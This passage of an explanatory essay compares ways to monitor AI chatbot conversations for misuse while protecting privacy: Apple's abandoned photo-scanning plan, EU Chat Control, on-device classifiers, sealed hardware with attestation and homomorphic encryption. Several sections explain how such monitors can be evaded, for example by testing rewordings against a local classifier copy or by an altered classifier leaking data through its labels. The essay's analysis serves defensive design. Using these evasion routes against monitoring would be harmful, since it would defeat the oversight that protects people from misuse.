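Comparing narrower pieces of information would reduce this problem. The software could extract the fingerprint of a malicious file or the internet address of a target, then look for the same item elsewhere. Security companies already share such details about attacks. These matches would connect hackers who reuse a tool or attack the same target, but not those who change both.

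OpenAI can also compare alerts across customers. If six customers have severe cyberattack alerts in the same week, it can ask them to look for a connection. But employees rushing to test their own systems after rumors of a newly discovered software flaw might trigger the same six alerts.

Amazon and Google run the safeguards for customers who use Claude through their managed cloud services, and keep the data in their own environments. A group that uses stolen accounts at Amazon, Google and Anthropic may therefore leave part of the evidence with each company. The 30-day rule has a similar weakness on Amazon's service, because Amazon doesn't share the conversations covered by the rule with Anthropic either.

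### Appeals without the text

A customer appealing an action by OpenAI can choose whether to share the relevant conversations. The choice is not entirely free, because OpenAI may become more suspicious of customers that don't share them.

Suppose OpenAI receives severe alerts about 100 customers, half of whom are malicious. Of the 50 innocent customers, 40 share their conversations and clear their names. The other ten are hospitals and law firms that aren't allowed to share theirs. None of the malicious customers share anything. That leaves 60 customers who haven't shared their conversations, of whom 50, or 83 percent, are malicious. OpenAI now has a stronger case for banning each of the 60, although ten of them withheld their conversations only to protect the confidentiality of their patients or clients.

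An independent reviewer bound by professional secrecy could help these ten customers by reading their conversations and telling OpenAI only whether each alert was correct. OpenAI would need to trust the reviewer, and some legal duties might forbid showing the conversations even to them, but this would still be fairer than treating confidentiality as evidence of guilt.

The reviewer would also need to know that the text was genuine, since a malicious customer could rewrite an incriminating conversation before submitting it. A provider can detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Deleting the record wouldn't help much either, because OpenAI's index would point to a missing file.

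Anthropic's design avoids some of these appeals by letting the customer judge the flag first. A law firm can dismiss a false positive without showing privileged text to anyone outside the firm. But if Anthropic later closes the firm's account because of its classifiers' results, the firm faces the same choice between defending itself and protecting its clients.

### What consumers get

Most people who use AI can't use any of the customer-held designs. OpenAI's design excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic likewise offers its safeguards to organizations, and it offers customer-managed keys only on its Enterprise plans and developer platform.

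Alerting consumers would achieve little, since someone planning an attack won't act on an alert about himself. But consumers could still be better protected under controlled review. The access logs that Anthropic offers to eligible organizations would be valuable to the nurse, who has no other way to find out whether a stranger has read about her drinking.

Estonian residents can log in to a state website and see which public bodies have looked up their data in several official databases. An AI provider could similarly show users when and why a person opened one of their conversations, delaying the notice if it would spoil an investigation. Nearly all users would probably find that nobody had read their conversations, and those whose conversations a reviewer had opened by mistake could complain.

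## Classifying conversations on the device or in sealed hardware

An access notice would tell the nurse that somebody had read her question, but some designs aim to prevent anyone at the provider from reading it. Software would check the question on her phone before sending it, or inside a part of a processor that the provider's engineers can't look into. Either way, the provider would learn at most that the software had flagged something. Apple designed the best-known system of this kind in 2021, for photographs, and never switched it on.

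### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the US would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for known child sexual abuse images. Other companies ran such checks on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to do the matching so that the company would learn nothing about an ordinary user's pictures.

According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), each phone would hold a scrambled list of fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by child safety organizations. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash, which gives the same result for a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy. It would compare the fingerprint with the list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone's owner. The phone would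 upload the photo with a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result, the fingerprint and a reduced version of the photo.

Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had enough of them. This relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. With a threshold of two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each matching photo would supply one point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), and that requires a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Once an account reached the threshold, a second, independent fingerprinting program would check the matches, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork. An employee would then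 look at the reduced images, and Apple would close the account and report it.

The threshold deals very well with random errors. Suppose the phone wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million. About one in ten users with 100,000 photos would then have at least one false match, but if the errors are independent, the chance of having 30 is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Apple made the weaker claim that it would wrongly flag less than one account in a trillion per year. But errors aren't always independent, since someone who takes 40 pictures of the same scene gets 40 similar fingerprints. People can also cause errors on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and others soon produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint.

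*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of scanning on the device. Its 14 authors are security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of modern cryptography. The paper argues that such scanning is mass interception, even though it is automated and spread over millions of phones. Encrypting a message achieves little if software has already searched it. Unlike antivirus programs, which scan a device on its owner's behalf, this software would work against the owner. It would also give hackers, hostile states and abusive partners something new to exploit on the phone.

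Their main worry was that the list would grow. Users couldn't see what was on it, and only a policy decision kept Apple from adding other material. Apple promised to include only images listed by child safety organizations in at least two countries, which would have made it harder for one government to add a political poster. But a government could have passed a law requiring Apple to use a different list, and Apple could no longer have answered that it had no such system.

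Apple postponed the rollout within a month, according to an update to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, and abandoned the plan in December 2022. Apple adopted its critics' argument in 2023, when its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, told a child safety group that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to scan for other things.

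### Europe's dispute over private messages

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse material. Opponents called it "Chat Control". The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so in practice the scanning would have had to happen on people's phones. In 2023, the European Parliament said that orders should be a last resort and that a judicial authority should approve each one.

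The EU's member governments couldn't agree until November 2025, when they dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

Companies had been scanning unencrypted messages under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. On March 26, 2026, Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on April 3. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. They had no clear legal basis for doing so until the EU restored the exemption in late July. It now runs until April 2028 and excludes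 end-to-end encrypted messages.

By late November, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about what companies may look for. At least nine countries wanted to allow searches for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament wanted to allow only searches for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The next negotiating session was due on December 8.

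This history partly supports the warning about growing lists, because a debate about photographs soon extended to software that reads what people write. But the legislators spent four years narrowing the proposal and have so far kept it off people's phones.

The interim rules cover messages between people, so they don't directly govern chats with an AI model, but Parliament's distinction between known and new material is still relevant. Police have no catalog of known malicious prompts to match against, so a misuse classifier has to classify new text, which is the kind of scanning Parliament most wants to restrict.

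### Checking prompts on the user's device

For a chatbot, a small classifier on the user's phone or laptop would read each prompt and each response. It would send the provider a flag, or only a confirmation that the check had run.

Checking conversations on the device protects very little when the model is hosted, because the provider's computers receive the text anyway, whereas Apple might never have needed to read its users' photos. The provider may as well run a larger classifier on its own machines, where users can't interfere with it. Checking on the device is useful only if the text then goes somewhere the provider can't read it, or if the model also runs on the device. In the second case, the device's owner controls both programs and can delete the classifier.

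Even an owner who can't delete the classifier may be able to alter it to report every prompt as harmless. A zero-knowledge proof could prevent this by showing cryptographically that a particular program produced a particular result, without revealing the program's input. The proof would also have to show that the classifier read the same text the model received, or a hacker could have it check a harmless prompt and then send the model a request for ransomware. Such proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Phone makers can instead use a security chip to verify that an app is unmodified, but many business requests come from the customer's own servers, which the customer can change.

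Attackers can also study a classifier they possess. Someone who tries hundreds of rewordings against a hosted model leaves a record of refusals. With a copy of the classifier, they could run the same trials on their own device and send only the version that passes. Apple put NeuralHash on iPhones before announcing what it was for, but that didn't keep it secret.

Changes to the target list would be harder to notice than in Apple's plan. An update that trained the classifier to flag protest organizers would look like any other update, because people can't read a model's parameters the way they read a list. Some newer classifiers avoid part of this problem by applying a written policy supplied with each check. Users could read that policy, but a government could also change it within hours.

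A device has access only to its owner's conversations. It could store months of them and compare them without sending any text to the provider, which would help detect one person working slowly. It couldn't connect the 29 accounts of the propagandist in Bangladesh if they were used on different machines.

Apple's threshold of 30 works less well for prompts than for photos. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a security researcher gets two false flags a day and would pass the threshold in about two weeks. Someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous might need only one good answer, which they could get without reaching the threshold.

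### How good small classifiers are

OpenAI has published two safety classifiers that anyone can download. Its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares them with larger systems on an internal test. Each item comes with several policies, and the model gets credit only if it applies all of them correctly.

| Model | Items with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety model | 52.2% |
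| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |

These scores are from October 2025. One mistaken label makes a whole item count as wrong, so the scores don't mean that the classifiers are wrong about most conversations. The smaller model is a sixth the size of the larger one and scored less than three percentage points lower. It needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has but most phones don't.

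In 2024, Meta released a version of its Llama Guard classifier that takes up only 440 megabytes and runs on an ordinary phone. In Meta's tests, it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of harmless examples. The rate in daily use should be lower, because test sets contain more borderline cases than real traffic does. But it would have to be far lower to match Anthropic's weapons classifier, which flags 0.05 percent of real traffic in total.

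Small models do well on narrower tasks. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds names, addresses and other personal details in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. A program like this on the nurse's phone could remove her name and employer before her question leaves the phone. Deciding whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher is much harder than recognizing an address, so a phone-sized classifier would need a more capable check to back it up.

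### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts everything the sealed software writes to memory and keeps the key inside itself, so an engineer with full control of the server sees only encrypted data.

WhatsApp uses this hardware for a feature called Private Processing. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't normally read users' messages, but a user who wants an AI summary of a long group chat needs a bigger model than a phone can run. The phone therefore sends the messages to sealed hardware in Meta's data centers, after checking what software is running there. This check is called remote attestation. In a well-designed system it works like this:

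1. When the server starts, a security processor in the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, known as the measurement.
2. The user's phone sends the server a random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key. Only the sealed software holds the matching private key.
4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement is on a public list of approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent.
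5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages with the public key and sends them. If anything fails, it sends nothing.

In symbols, the chip produces

report = Sign(*H*(software), public key, random number)

where *H* is a hash function. If someone at Meta added one line that copied messages to a disk, *H*(software) would change and phones would refuse to connect. The signature proves that the chip's maker vouches for the hardware, and the random number proves that the report is new.

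An outside company relays the connection and hides the phone's internet address from Meta, and the sealed software deletes the messages after processing them, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

The phone's list of approved software deserves as much attention as the chip. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that builds the expected measurements into its open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

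Since 2024, Apple has run its phones' heavier AI tasks on sealed servers, which it calls Private Cloud Compute. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI said on November 25, 2026, that it had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The service runs OpenAI's most powerful models in sealed hardware. OpenAI offers it alongside Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse in records the customer holds.

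### Running a misuse classifier inside

WhatsApp's system already includes a safety check in sealed hardware, where a second model, the Output Guard, checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards. An AI provider could run a misuse classifier in the same kind of hardware. The classifier could block a harmful reply without telling anyone, or send the provider a label giving the category and severity, and the text would never leave the hardware.

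A secretly altered classifier could leak a confidential document through the labels it assigns. If it can choose among eight categories and four levels of severity, it has 32 possible labels, so each label can carry five bits of information. Over 1,000 requests, that adds up to 5,000 bits, enough to encode about 600 characters of the document. A small program between the classifier and the outside world could limit each account to one label a day, which would reduce the leak to roughly one letter per account per day.

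Misuse spread across several requests is harder to find. WhatsApp's hardware doesn't retain requests or identify who sent them, so it can't link ten harmless-looking questions from the same person. To find such patterns, a provider would have to give up some of this anonymity. It could tag each request with an account code and keep encrypted records that only approved software could decrypt. The software could then compare accounts at different companies, which is difficult when each company holds its own records. But the provider would again be storing everyone's conversations, and their privacy would depend entirely on the sealed hardware staying secure.

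A judge could still order the provider to write new software that extracts a conversation, but a secret order would be much harder to carry out. The new software would have a different measurement, so users' devices would reject it unless the provider added it to the public list, where outsiders could notice it.

Providers may decide that labels alone are not enough. In a blog post about its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI said that its future encrypted systems might pass serious cases to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what would stop a provider from widening the criteria for this exception. It calls for the hardware itself to report how often the exception is used, in a form outsiders can verify. That would be better than a promise, but it wouldn't show whether each use was justified,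 and some people at the provider could still get a readable copy of the conversations passed to them.

### Weaknesses and costs

Meta paid two security firms to examine Private Processing before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, found in 12 weeks of work. The other firm, NCC Group, listed 21 issues.

One of the serious flaws was a missing random number, without which a report the chip had signed once would stay valid indefinitely. Someone who stole a private key from one machine could have used it with an old report to pose as the sealed hardware and read whatever phones sent. Meta has since fixed this. Other serious flaws would have let someone controlling the host computer change how the sealed software behaved by feeding it altered settings or system tables, which the measurement didn't cover. In these cases the chips'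 encryption worked as designed, and the mistakes were in the software around it. Meta made these mistakes despite having far more resources than most AI companies, so a customer should expect similar ones in the first version of any rival system.

The chips are also vulnerable to physical attacks, which manufacturers generally don't promise to resist. In 2025, researchers broke the protections of AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the machine. This vulnerability is serious here because the provider or its cloud company controls the buildings that house the machines, and the provider is one of the parties the hardware is supposed to keep out. Apple X-rays its circuit boards to detect tampering. It also routes requests so that an attacker who has broken into one server can't steer a chosen person's traffic to it, but a spy inside the company could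 still read any requests that happened to reach that server.

Running a model in sealed hardware takes little extra computing. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown was below 7 percent for most typical language model requests, and smaller for large models. Older chips lack the feature, so the provider needs enough chips that have it. OpenAI says it is still adding capacity and has given no date for general release. It hasn't announced a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

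The larger drawback of sealed hardware may be that it makes the service harder to run. Engineers normally look at the text to find out why a model gave a strange answer or a classifier started blocking chemistry homework. With sealed hardware they can't, so they have to rely on test cases or on conversations that users volunteer.

### Who has to check the code

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software keeps conversations confidential. If the approved version copies every tenth conversation to an employee, the phone's check will still pass. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the code to see what it does with conversations.

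Outsiders need to be able to match the source code to the measurement as well as read it. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published code into exactly the program the provider runs and get the same measurement. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds as another high-severity problem in Meta's system, because changing a single instruction could have created a back door that no reviewer would find. By late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, according to the LessWrong essay. Apple had published parts of its source code, and Google had published none.

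A further difficulty is that AI providers want to keep their models secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat sealed hardware as a way to protect both the customer's data and the model's parameters, which are worth stealing. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a provider was running the same model as yesterday, but they couldn't examine it. Publishing the misuse classifier would also be a problem, because attackers could use it to practice evading detection.

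Independent auditors could examine the secret parts under a duty of confidentiality and publish the fingerprints of the versions they approved. Meta's second audit, a partial precedent, covered the instructions given to the Output Guard and the public records of software versions and prompts (NCC Group, 2025). An auditor that the provider chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, so large customers or a regulator might want to appoint their own.

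A misuse classifier also changes more often than a program that summarizes chats, because attackers adapt. If every update needs weeks of auditing, the provider will either fall behind the attackers or skip the audit. The provider could avoid much of this auditing by separating the classifier from the small program that limits what leaves the hardware. That program would rarely need to change, and as long as it lets out only one label a day, a bad classifier can do only limited damage to privacy, though it can still wrongly flag people.

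### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust a chip. In a simple case, the computer combines an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4 into an encrypted 7 and learns none of the three numbers:

Decrypt(Encrypt(*a*) ⊕ Encrypt(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Here ⊕ is the operation the computer performs on the encrypted values. With a similar operation for multiplication, the computer can in principle run any program, including a language model. The user would send an encrypted question and receive an encrypted answer that only they could read.

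Companies already use the method for small tasks. An iPhone can look up whether a caller is a known spammer without revealing the number to the service that keeps the list. Language models require far more arithmetic, and each step takes much longer on encrypted data. In 2024, a research system called THOR took about ten minutes to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on a passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), using one graphics chip. Without encryption, this takes a fraction of a second. GPT-3, from 2020, was already about 1,600 times larger than BERT-base, and a chatbot has to run its model again for each token it writes. Faster methods and specialized chips will reduce the delay, but running a hosted chatbot of today's quality on encrypted data is still far from practical.

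The main obstacle to using homomorphic encryption for misuse monitoring, more than its speed, is that the provider can't read the result. If the provider runs a classifier on an encrypted question, the label is encrypted too, and only the user has the key. The provider would have to ask a suspected hacker to decrypt the label and report it honestly. Cryptographers have ways around this, such as splitting the key between the user and an independent body, but then someone has to be trusted with part of the key.

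### Comparing the designs

The table includes the arrangements in which the provider or the customer stores the text. "Software" means programs that read the text without showing it to a person.

| Design | Who can read the text | Cross-request detection | Can outsiders verify it? | In use for AI conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stores text and reviews flags | Provider's software and approved staff | Yes, across its customers | Only through audits | Yes |
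| Zero data retention with checks on single requests | Provider's software, briefly | No | Only through audits | Yes |
| Customer holds the records | Customer and provider's software | Yes, at least within one customer | Partly, through key logs | Phased rollout and public beta |
| Classifier on the device, hosted model | User and provider's software | One device only | Yes, but attackers can study it too | No known large deployment |
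| Sealed hardware without history | User and sealed software | No | Partly | Yes for phone features, pilot for OpenAI's strongest models |
| Sealed hardware with encrypted history | User and sealed software | Yes, in principle across customers | Partly | No known large deployment |
| Homomorphic encryption | User only | Only if someone can decrypt the result | Yes, the method is public | No, too slow |

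Sealed hardware with encrypted history has the best combination of entries, but it is also the least tested. A flaw in the seal would expose the whole history, whereas in WhatsApp's present system it would expose only the messages in use at that moment. A provider could limit the damage by keeping only a few days of history, but it would then catch fewer slow attacks.

Sealed hardware also suits people who can't hold their own records. WhatsApp and Apple already provide it to ordinary phone users, who don't need a cloud account or security team because their phones do the checking. OpenAI's pilot covers only businesses so far, but Faisal reported that the employee leading it called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". The nurse's phone would run the check in the background and refuse to send her question if the check failed.
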